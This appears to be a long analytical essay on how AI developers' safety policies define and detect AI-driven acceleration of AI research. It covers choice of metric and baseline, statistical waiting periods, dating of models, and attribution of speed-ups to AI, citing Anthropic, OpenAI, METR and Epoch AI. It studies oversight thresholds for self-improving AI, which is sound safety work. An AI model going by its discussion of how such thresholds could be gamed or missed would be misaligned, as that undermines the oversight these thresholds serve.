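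A change in the delay before release can look like a change in the pace of research. Suppose a company finishes two models 60 days apart, then releases the first 60 days after finishing it and the second 20 days after finishing it. The releases will be 20 days apart, so the company will appear to be working three times as fast as it is. A company could also keep its best model for internal research, and the release record would then show no progress even while that model was helping to build better ones.

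Safety work distorts the count in the other direction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and says the largest planned training run remained on hold. If the pause delayed GPT-6 Astra by the full two weeks, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken 42 days without it. The step from o1 to o3 took 132 or 216 days, depending on the dates used, so the later step would have been 3.1 or 5.1 times as fast. Whether this one step counts as a fivefold speed-up could therefore depend on the safety pause and the choice of dates.

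Such delays may become more common. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The interval between releases could then grow even as AI took over more of the research.

A better date would be the day a model first reached a fixed score on an internal test, minus any time the company spent on a declared pause. Outsiders couldn't look that up, so an auditor would have to check it. This drawback seems acceptable because release dates are least informative when a company's internal models are much more capable than its products, which is the situation the clause is meant for.

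### Three years of progress before a halt

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the May 2026 LessWrong post that proposed halting at a two-month time horizon, argues that the clause would take effect too late. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate first. This estimate assumes that "several months" means six and that progress, once it reaches five times the old speed, stays there.

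Six months at five times the normal speed gives 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. To reach three years, the other half-year has to come from the period when progress was speeding up. If the pace rose steadily from normal to fivefold over two months, it would average three times normal and add six months of progress, for a total of three years. If the rise took a year, it would add three years of progress, for a total of five and a half.

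The figure is therefore reasonable for a fast take-off with a six-month wait, but it includes progress that would have happened anyway. In the example with a two-month rise, eight calendar months pass, and subtracting them leaves 28 months of extra progress. If "several months" means three, an immediate jump to fivefold speed gives only 12 months of extra progress. However, a shorter wait makes a false alarm more likely.

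If each model generation took four weeks, OpenAI would go through about three generations in three months and six or seven in six months. It would have made an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 that many times before the clause required it to stop.

OpenAI's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is enough by itself to cross the threshold and should appear before the three years of progress. The paper argues that a model better than the best human researchers is still too late a warning, and that OpenAI names no benchmark or method for recognising one.

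How much the leading indicator helps depends on how research speeds up. If one model overtakes the best scientists and the acceleration follows, the indicator warns OpenAI in time. But thousands of merely competent agents might produce the same acceleration while people still choose the projects, and then the indicator would give no warning. OpenAI's account of its research seems closer to the second case. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which handles well-defined tasks under human direction, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

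OpenAI's High level serves as an earlier warning, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached it. It requires stronger security but no halt. OpenAI intended to have made significant progress by this point on the safety research and security needed for Critical, so the criticism applies to the timing of the halt and not to all of OpenAI's precautions.

OpenAI also doesn't have to wait for the full several months. Its framework calls for extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach a Critical level, and in August it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It could do the same after a single four-week generation. But this would be at its discretion, and the company would be judging itself. The May post points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator.

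The August restrictions also suggest that a halt would need to cover more than one model. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but its researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving capacity to other models. Restricting one model can be sensible when the danger is that model's hacking ability. It would do much less about a feedback loop, because the researchers and their agents could carry on with the remaining models.

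## Choosing the baseline period

Whatever metric a developer uses, the current rate of progress means little until it is divided by a baseline rate. The baseline can be the rate over a fixed span of years, a single recent year, or a rolling recent period. It can also be an estimate of how fast progress would be today without AI's help.

The choice of baseline period matters because progress has been uneven. The table shows the best public ECI score at the end of each year, based on data Epoch AI published for models up to December 2025.

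| Year | Best model at the end of the year | ECI | Gain during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 11.7 |

Doubling the pace would mean 14 points a year with 2023 as the baseline and 33 with 2024. The older scores are imprecise (GPT-4's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7), so the gains for single years are even less precise.

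### A fixed span of years

Anthropic used 2018–2024 as its baseline until April 2026, and in 2025 it estimated progress over that period at 35x a year in effective compute. Google DeepMind chose 2020–2024, apparently in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, adopted in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). By version 3, in September 2025, it was comparing progress with "historical rates" and no longer specified years.

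A fixed span's main advantage is that everyone can know the baseline before the test. A company that has published a number can't quietly move it when a model gets close. Using several years also averages out lucky and unlucky ones, and the years before 2024 predate most of the help AI now gives to research, so nobody has to estimate that help and subtract it. Google DeepMind gave up most of these advantages when it stopped naming years, because a judge can now choose whichever past period supports the verdict they want.

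Even a fixed baseline period needs exact start and end dates. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic specified early 2018 to early 2024, but in version 3.0 it wrote only "2018 – 2024", which could include all of 2024. The average ECI gain for 2022 and 2023 is 8.4 points a year. Including 2024 raises the average to 11.1, so doubling it would require 22 points a year instead of 17.

Earlier years are also hard to measure with newer metrics. When Epoch AI later studied acceleration, its ECI series began in March 2022, which leaves out more than half of Anthropic's baseline period. Someone applying version 3.0 would have had to measure the early years another way and deal with the problems of changing methods.

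The biggest problem with a fixed baseline period is that progress can rise above the baseline rate for ordinary reasons, such as larger budgets, more hiring, and occasional improvements in training methods. If the yearly gain started at 8 points and rose by 2 points each year for these reasons, it would double in four years without any feedback loop.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster from April 2024 onward than it had before. With the earlier period as the baseline, progress would already have nearly reached a twofold threshold, at about 1.9 times the baseline rate. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, and automated researchers contributed little to it.

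Epoch AI also found a speed-up in METR's time horizon, but it was only 40% and came in October 2024. A developer that measured progress by time horizons would have seen well short of a doubling in the pace of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) checked the result with a stricter method. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier AI models only, tested how well the curve predicted the later ones, and then repeated this with a longer record. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. A curve with an extra bend always fits old data better, but it predicts new data better only if the bend is real, so testing on later models guards against some of the false alarms that a simple search for breaks produces.

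Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks. Overall, two straight lines described these three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Anyone using the non-reasoning trend as the baseline would therefore have declared a twofold threshold crossed, and perhaps a threefold one.

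The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the fit could have missed a break. But the other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in AI capabilities as a whole may have sped up less than the ECI indicates.

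Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. If progress has been accelerating smoothly all along, there was never a steady rate to use as a fixed baseline, and the multiplier depends on how far back the baseline period lies.

A developer can keep the fixed baseline period and also test what caused a speed-up, which would have prevented a false verdict in 2024 or 2025. But the speed test would then have filtered out very little, so the decision would have depended on the cause of the speed-up, which is much harder to establish than its size.

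### A single recent year

OpenAI compares the pace of its model generations with 2024. A recent year has practical advantages over a long span. The company still has the records, many of its staff worked there that year, and some benchmarks from then are still useful. Budgets and methods have also changed less since 2024 than since 2018, so the multiplier includes less ordinary growth.

One year is a small sample, however. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. Had it waited until January, the frontier's gain for 2024 would have been 10.6 points instead of 16.5, and the gain for 2025 would have been 17.6 instead of 11.7. A delay of a month would have turned 2024 from the faster of the two years into the slower, and cut the pace required for a fivefold speed-up from 82 points a year to 53. (OpenAI counts generations, not points, but a single year contains even fewer generations than scores.)

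The year 2024 was also unusual because it contains the break that Epoch AI found, which puts part of the year on the old trend and part on the new. Using it as the baseline makes OpenAI's fivefold test more demanding than it appears, because on this record five times the pace of 2024 is almost ten times the average pace of the two years before.

A single-year baseline becomes outdated, as any fixed baseline does. By 2030, a 2024 baseline will have most of the faults that the 2018–2024 baseline has now.

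### A rolling recent period

With a rolling baseline, a developer compares current progress with progress over the previous year or two, and the baseline period moves forward over time. One-off gains therefore drop out of the comparison after a while. In 2026, a baseline of the previous two years would have been 14 points a year, so the faster pace that came with reasoning models would have counted as normal, and only a further speed-up would have raised the multiplier. The comparison also uses models that have taken many of the same tests, which makes the measurement more reliable.

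None of the three developers has adopted a purely rolling baseline, though Google DeepMind's phrase "historical rates" would allow one. METR came fairly close in November 2026, when it compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A rolling baseline can hide the acceleration that a threshold is meant to detect, because the baseline rises as progress speeds up. Suppose a feedback loop makes progress 50% faster every year. Compared with the previous year, the multiplier is always 1.5. After four years, progress is about five times its original speed, but it still has not crossed a twofold threshold, which would require its speed to double in a single year.

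A longer window makes gradual acceleration easier to detect. In the same example, the multiplier is 1.8 against the average of the previous two years and 2.1 against the previous three. Whether the developer crosses its threshold therefore depends on one extra year in the window, which most readers of a policy would take for a technical detail. But a window long enough to catch gradual acceleration also starts to behave like a fixed span, and an ordinary speed-up keeps the multiplier raised for years.

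A rolling comparison seems more useful as an alarm for sudden changes than as the threshold itself. After two successive alarms, each for a 1.5-fold speed-up, a company's pace would have more than doubled, but the company would have to multiply the two speed-ups to see this.

### The rate without AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a multiplier whose baseline is the hypothetical rate of progress without AI's help. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, so a value of 2 does not mean that overall progress is twice as fast.

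This baseline best fits the threshold's purpose. If a company triples its spending on chips, progress would be faster with or without AI, so most of the effect cancels out. If good ideas become harder to find, that effect mostly cancels out too. The remaining difference is AI's contribution to its own development, which drives the feedback loop.

No one can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. To measure that rate, a company would have to run a second copy of itself for about a year, with the same chips and staff but no AI tools. In practice, it has to guess by asking its researchers or building a model, and the multiplier is sensitive to the guess. Suppose the frontier is gaining 14 points a year. If progress without AI would have been 10 points, the multiplier is 1.4, and if it would have been 6, the multiplier is 2.3. Benchmark scores can't show which guess is right, and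 the company making it has a strong interest in the answer.

The thought experiment also leaves unclear which uses of AI to remove. Training a reasoning model usually involves other AI models, which write practice problems or grade the answers. If these count as AI help, the no-AI rate may have been very low since 2024, because the method might not work without them. The multiplier could then have exceeded 2 as early as 2024, when hardly anyone thought that AI was automating research.

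A narrower rule would count only the work that employees would otherwise do themselves, such as writing code and running experiments. This is closer to what people usually mean by automated research. But it could miss a model that was mediocre at researchers' normal tasks but so good at mass-producing training material that progress accelerated sharply anyway. Such a model doesn't seem very likely in the near term, so the narrower rule is probably better, but a policy has to state which rule it uses.

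A no-AI baseline can also give a multiplier of 2 when progress has not sped up, if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic had to address this case in 2026.

### Anthropic's wording from version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic rewrote its baseline twice in under five months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, set the threshold at the point where Anthropic determined that a model "could compress" two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic called this wording a "working operationalization". Because the determination was about a model's ability, Anthropic could in principle have made it before progress sped up at all.

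Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2, 2026) replaced the fixed span with a no-AI baseline. The company would now look for double the rate of progress it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". The same version introduced the separate test of replacing all of the company's researchers, the requirement that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the footnote in which 9x a year becomes 81x.

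On its policy page, Anthropic called these changes a minor clarification of the difference between progress and productivity. In the changelog attached to the policy, it also called them mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold, meant to better reflect its underlying intent. The changelog description is fairer, since replacing an observed rate with a hypothetical one is a substantive change. Anthropic did not explain in either place why it dropped the 2018–2024 baseline. One plausible reason is that ordinary progress had nearly overtaken that baseline.

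The changelog lists no change to the acceleration threshold in version 3.2 (April 29) or version 3.3 (May 26). Those versions dealt mainly with outside review, updates on individual models and the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

The next change came on July 8 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Progress now has to be double the expected no-AI rate and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI help. It also has to seem likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration if it continued, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" to this.

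Anthropic said people had asked whether it would cross the threshold if progress were constant or slowing, but still dramatically faster than without AI tools. The company decided it would not. If AI-driven gains are only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, they may keep doing so, and there would be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

This is a sensible answer for a threshold about runaway progress, but it leaves out how heavily a company in that position depends on AI for its research. If the slowdown from other causes ended, the company's progress could speed up sharply with little warning.

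Let r be the present rate, n the rate expected without AI, and f the fastest extended rate observed without AI. The speed test was r ≥ 2n in version 3.1 and is r ≥ 2 × max(n, f) in version 3.4, so the newer test is never easier to meet than the older one. The table applies the wordings to three invented cases. Rates are in points per year, the average for 2018–2024 is 8, and f is 10. The table treats version 3.0 purely as a comparison of speeds.

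| Case | r | n | Multiplier, version 3.0 | Multiplier, version 3.1 | Multiplier, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder and AI makes up the difference | 11 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Budgets grow a lot and AI helps a little | 18 | 15 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AI doubles a steady pace | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only version 3.4 gives the intended answer in all three cases, because it uses both baselines. The hypothetical rate prevents a spending boom from counting as acceleration, and the observed rate prevents a company from crossing the threshold just because of a pessimistic guess about what it could do without AI.

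The timing of the change is more troubling, because version 3.4 took effect one week before July 15, the date up to which Anthropic's August risk report covered its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that in general the bar for changing a rule should be much higher when a company may be about to trigger it, since a commitment made in advance is meant to hold when it becomes inconvenient. He expects any leading developer that technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite the threshold or find another way around it. However, he had no great objection to this change and found the new wording harder to parse "but fine". Anthropic went on to declare the stricter threshold met in November, so the rewrite did not let it avoid the question for long.

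Using the fastest period biases the baseline upward, because luck or measurement error will usually have raised the rate in that period above what the company could sustain. Requiring the period to span three generations reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In Epoch AI's public scores, leaving out undated models, nine Claude models from Claude 2 to Claude Opus 4.5 each set a new high among Claude models. If each step between them counts as a generation, scores rose by 15 points a year in the fastest three-generation period, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 8 in the slowest, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average over the whole series was 13, so using the fastest period raises the threshold for a doubling from 26 points a year to 30.

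### When AI help became significant

Under version 3.4, only progress made without significant AI help can set the observed baseline. The baseline period must therefore end by the time AI help became significant, but Anthropic has not defined "significant" or named a date in the policy.

For the industry as a whole, the date the clean period ended could nearly double the threshold. The ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before it. If the clean period ended in early 2024, the threshold is 2 times the earlier pace, which the speedup from reasoning models almost reaches by itself. If it lasted through 2025, the faster pace becomes the baseline, and the threshold is 3.8 times the earlier pace.

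Anthropic's view supports a later date. In its August 2026 risk report, which Zinner quotes, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up. It also believed that its models had been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster trends up to July 2026. If so, the clean period includes at least part of 2025 but not the first half of 2026. METR's baseline, which ends in October 2025, is consistent with this.

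Figures on coding suggest an earlier start. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An eightfold increase is unlikely to have begun only in the last few months. But more code does not necessarily mean more progress, since much of the extra code may have been worth little. AI could have written most of a company's code for some time before it significantly changed the pace of research.

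The dispute about 2025 may matter less for Anthropic than it seems. On the public scores, its fastest three steps ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so closing the clean period at any later point that year would leave the baseline at 15 points. Closing it in October 2024 would lower the baseline to about 12. Anthropic's internal measures may give a different result, since the company saw a speed-up in 2025 that doesn't stand out in the public scores.

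A developer unsure when to close the clean period should choose the earlier date. Closing it too late includes AI's help in the baseline. If AI had already made progress 20% faster in the stretch that sets the baseline, for example, a measured doubling would really be a 2.4-fold speed-up, and the warning would come late. No other condition in the policy corrects a baseline that is too high. Closing the period too early leaves out ordinary improvements, which then look like acceleration, but the requirement that automation be a plausible cause can still correct that mistake. The developer should publish the date and the rate measured up to it before the next model is ready.

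## How long a speed-up must last before it counts

After choosing a metric and a baseline, a developer still has to decide how long progress must stay fast before the threshold takes effect. A developer that acts on the first unusually good model will often be reacting to a fluke, but if it waits a full year while progress runs at twice the baseline rate, two years' worth of progress will have happened before it acts.

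Todd faced this problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic seemed to have made about six months of progress on its index in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. It might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount that it couldn't sustain, or AI might have been speeding up the company's research. Todd thought the last explanation less likely, but one model's result is consistent with all four, so he proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were above trend too.

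### How many models it takes

Suppose a company releases a new frontier model every two months and its capability index has been rising by 13.6 points a year, as Anthropic's did before Mythos Preview. Individual models typically score 2 points above or below the trend line. Then the pace doubles to 27.2 points a year.

To measure the new pace, an analyst fits a straight line to the models since the change. The standard error of the slope is the typical amount by which the fitted slope misses the true one:

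standard error = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here σ is the scatter of 2 points, tᵢ is the date of each model in years, and t̄ is the average date. For n models spaced d years apart, the sum equals d² × n(n² − 1)/12. Three models spaced two months apart give (1/6)² × 2, or 0.056, so the standard error is 2/√0.056, or 8.5 points a year. The speed-up of 13.6 points a year is only 1.6 standard errors, and analysts usually want at least two before they treat a difference as real. A fourth model cuts the standard error to 5.4 points a year, which brings the speed-up to 2.5 standard errors.

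| Models since the change | Months from first to last | Standard error (points a year) | Doubling, in standard errors | Fivefold speed-up, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| 7 | 12 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 24.0 |

The test becomes useful at six months but is not yet reliable. If the company requires a difference of two standard errors, it will detect a real doubling 34% of the time with three models, 70% with four and 94% with five. Detection shows only that progress has sped up. Telling a doubling from a 1.5-fold speed-up takes six models, or ten months, because the two differ by just 6.8 points a year.

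The calculation treats the old slope as known exactly, but this makes little difference. If the company fitted the old slope to eight earlier models at the same spacing, the result would fall from 2.5 standard errors to 2.4. The scatter matters more, because with 3 points instead of 2, four models give only 1.7 standard errors. The formula also assumes that each model's deviation from the line is independent of the last one's, whereas Mythos 5 kept most of the lead that Mythos Preview had gained. When deviations persist like this, extra models add less information, so a speed-up must last longer before it counts.

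For longer records, the wait grows roughly with the cube root of σ² × d. Eight times the scatter should therefore quadruple the wait, which matches the simulations by Ho and colleagues. Their detection time of two to three months assumed 40 to 120 models a year across the whole industry. For one company with six models a year, the cube-root rule gives about four to eight months.

### Progress during the wait

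Six months at double speed brings a year's worth of normal progress. At five times the old speed it brings 30 months' worth.

A fivefold speed-up needs less than six months of evidence, however. In the example, two models two months apart put it at 3.2 standard errors, and ten months' worth of progress has passed by then. Gathering the evidence therefore takes about a year's worth of normal progress at either speed, so a fixed waiting period can't suit both. OpenAI's "several months" is longer than a fivefold speed-up needs on these assumptions, and is a large part of why one critic estimates that three years' worth of progress would pass before a halt.

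The longer wait does protect against one-off jumps, which the standard error doesn't account for. A jump like Mythos Preview's can make the slope appear to nearly double for six months if the analyst starts the new line at the last model before the jump. Starting the line at the jump avoids this, because only later models can raise the slope.

A company could instead base its threshold on how far the frontier is ahead of the old trend line. It might act once that lead reaches six months' worth of progress and has grown over two successive models. This would take about six months if progress were twice as fast, and two to four months if it were five times as fast. Mythos Preview alone would not have met this threshold, since its lead was about five months and did not grow with Mythos 5.

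### Observed and expected speed-ups

OpenAI's "sustainably for several months" requires a record of fast progress, while Anthropic's "observe or expect" also allows a forecast. In the worked example, a company relying on observation would cross the threshold about six months after the pace changed. A company that became convinced a year before the change that the doubling was coming could cross it 18 months earlier. Anthropic doesn't specify how soon an expected doubling must arrive or how confident the company must be, so the crossing date depends heavily on who makes the forecast.

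Both policies require some forecasting. Even after observing a doubling, Anthropic must judge whether the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. "Sustainably" also requires a judgement about the future, which a long record may not settle. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth in task horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If so, a speed-up could last two years and still not be sustainable.

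The forecast also can't come from extending the old trend, because that assumes no acceleration. When Ho and colleagues extended the frontier's trend line from September 2024, it fell slightly short of the following year's models, because reasoning models were just arriving. Someone inside a laboratory might have expected this, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the index alone.

Until April 2026, Anthropic's wording included a time window, because two years of progress had to fit "into a single year". Applied literally to observed progress, this would mean waiting for seven models in the example, which gives far more certainty than a precaution needs.

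The events of 2026 show how far apart the dates can be. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's announcement, based on a forecast, came nearly four months later, on November 10. At double speed, that gap is almost eight months' worth of progress. Zinner notes, however, that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the announcement, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

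Internal data could shorten the wait before an observed speed-up counts, because a company has more evidence than a handful of releases. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR had about 11 weeks of access to such data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. But METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

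### Which date to give a model

An analyst can date a model by the end of its training, its first internal use or its public release. The choice affects the slope only if the gaps between these dates change or if the analyst uses different types of date for different models.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, and Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview 61 days later, on April 7. The gain of about 8 points was 3.6 times the old pace. But Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24. Dating that model by internal use and Opus 4.6 by release would shorten the gap to 19 days and raise the multiplier to 11. That figure would be wrong, both because it mixes two kinds of dates and because the published score belongs to the final version of the model, not the one staff had in February. Todd notes that if full release took another month, Mythos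 Preview would represent six months of progress in three months instead of two, which would lower the multiplier from 3 to 2.

Public release is the easiest date to check, so it suits a long trend line. The end of training is closer to the research but harder to date, because developers keep refining a model and save many versions. First internal use seems the best date for deciding when a company crossed its threshold, since a model can speed up research from that day. A record of releases can miss a model that is used only internally. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, describes an unreleased "Model 2" that was 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, equal to about six weeks of progress at the old pace.

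Anthropic's policy partly covers this case. Once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If research is moving at double speed, it will advance in those 30 days as far as it would normally advance in two months.

A model's own effect on research shows up even later. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card points out that any acceleration up to that model came from earlier models, and that its own contribution would appear only in its successors. If the first successor built with a model's help arrives after two months, the four models needed in the worked example take eight months from first internal use.

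### Choosing the breakpoint after the fact

An analyst who has already seen the scores will tend to split the trend just before the best run of models. Suppose the pace in the worked example has not changed. A line through the latest four models will show a doubling by chance less than 1% of the time. If the analyst tries the latest two, three and four models and reports the steepest line, the chance rises to about 23%. Most of those false alarms come from the two-model line, which also detects a real change soonest.

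Anthropic reported all three of its breakpoints for Mythos Preview, with ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, which is better than reporting only the highest. But each breakpoint started the later segment at one of the three preceding models, so the jump to Mythos Preview counted towards every ratio. Leaving out models that don't set a record has a similar effect. A model that scores 4 points above the old trend line by luck stays ahead of it for three and a half months, and any ordinary model released in that time is left out. This excluded Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were both close to the old line.

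Estimating the breakpoint with a program removes the temptation to pick a convenient date, but Ho and colleagues still got frequent false alarms when they did this. In the real data, the estimated break came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A date estimated this way can therefore be a poor guide to what caused the change.

A company can avoid most of this by fixing the breakpoint before the scores arrive. It could choose an event, such as the day its staff began using a new model, or a rule, such as always comparing the latest four frontier models with the baseline. The speed-up may begin after the chosen date, however. If progress doubled four months after that date, the average pace over the first ten months would be only 1.6 times the old one. Always comparing the latest four models adapts better, but it requires a new test with every release. Six independent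 tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in 26% of years.

Statisticians handle repeated checks with sequential tests, which limit the total chance of a false alarm across all the checks. Ho and colleagues suggest these tests as an improvement on their own method. A simple version divides the 5% chance among the six tests, which raises the threshold for each from about 1.6 standard errors to 2.4. With four models, a real doubling would exceed that threshold only slightly more than half the time, so the stricter test would delay detection somewhat.

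In its April 2026 study of past accelerations, Epoch AI let its piecewise line bend only if the better fit outweighed a penalty for the extra complexity. It also checked whether dropping any one model would change which curve predicted best, to see if the result depended on a single unusual release. Finally, it repeated the analysis on scores filled in day by day between frontier models, because a company that releases more often can otherwise appear to be progressing faster. These precautions work well on a record of several years, but they don't solve the shortage of models in the first months of a company's speed-up.

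Weak early evidence can still turn out to be right. METR's first hint of faster growth in task horizons came from very few models, but its later data also showed faster growth. A company that ignored everything below two standard errors would have missed that warning. It would do better to start investigating at the first unusual model, when looking into the causes still takes little work, and save the stricter test for deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

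## Separating AI's contribution from other causes

A company that has measured a lasting speed-up still has to find out what caused it. Anthropic and OpenAI both require AI to be a cause, since a company could cross a threshold based on total pace alone by buying chips, hiring people or finding a better training method.

Several causes, none of them dramatic, can together nearly double the pace of progress without any contribution from AI. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows 9x a year, with 3x from training compute and 3x from efficiency. Suppose that one year the company raises its training compute 5x instead of 3x, a new training method brings a one-off 3x gain, and doubling the number of researchers makes efficiency improve 1.4 times as fast as usual. Effective compute then grows by 5 × 3 × 3^1.4, or about 70x, which is 1.9 times the old pace on a log scale.

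In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says it cares about a model's own contribution to the pace of AI development, not the total pace of the company using it. It still treats the total pace as a useful first check. If progress has not sped up, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not speeding it up. If progress has sped up, someone has to investigate why.

### Who made the discoveries

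To explain the Mythos Preview jump, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. They confirmed that the weaker models available at the time had not helped much. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details would help competitors. It gave some outside reviewers more information.

Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, since it focused on claims in the model's favour and could have missed contributions that nobody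 had noticed.

Interviews are more likely to reveal one big discovery by a model than thousands of small time savings. If AI had let a team run its experiments in two-thirds of the time, the researchers would have reached their idea sooner and could still truthfully call it their own. Anthropic's attribution to human research is plausible because the earlier models were so limited, but outsiders have to take most of it on trust.

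Even with perfect records, AI's share of the acceleration might not have a single value. Suppose hiring alone would make research 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would do the same, and the two together would roughly double it. If AI is counted first, it raises the pace from 1 to 1.4 and accounts for 40% of the gain. If hiring is counted first, AI raises the pace from 1.4 to 2 and accounts for 60%. Anyone who reports a percentage should therefore say how they calculated it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

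### From progress back to labour

Another way to test whether AI caused a speed-up is to calculate how much it would have to help researchers, then check whether it helps that much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates the help required to double overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold.

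Automated researchers do not make a company's stock of chips grow faster, so efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates the required factor at about 2.5 to 3, which is right if efficiency supplied between two-thirds and half of past progress. If it supplied only a third, it would have to improve four times as fast. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

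Efficiency gains in turn need two inputs, labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

research output = Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ

L is labour, K is experiment compute, and a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If experiment compute stays on its old path and efficiency has to improve e times as fast, labour has to rise by a factor of e^(1/a). Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally, so a is 0.5 and labour has to rise by e². That gives a researcher uplift of 4x to 9x. The answer changes a great deal with the weight:

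| Weight of labour | Efficiency 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2x | 4.6x | 6.2x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.4 | 5.7x | 9.9x | 16x |
| 0.3 | 10x | 21x | 39x |

Anthropic made a similar estimate in April and got a much higher figure. Its technical staff reported an average uplift of about 4x from Mythos Preview, compared with no AI help. The company calculated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40x. It did not publish the calculation, but a labour weight of 0.3 and a tripling of efficiency growth would produce almost the same number. With those values, a 12x uplift would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

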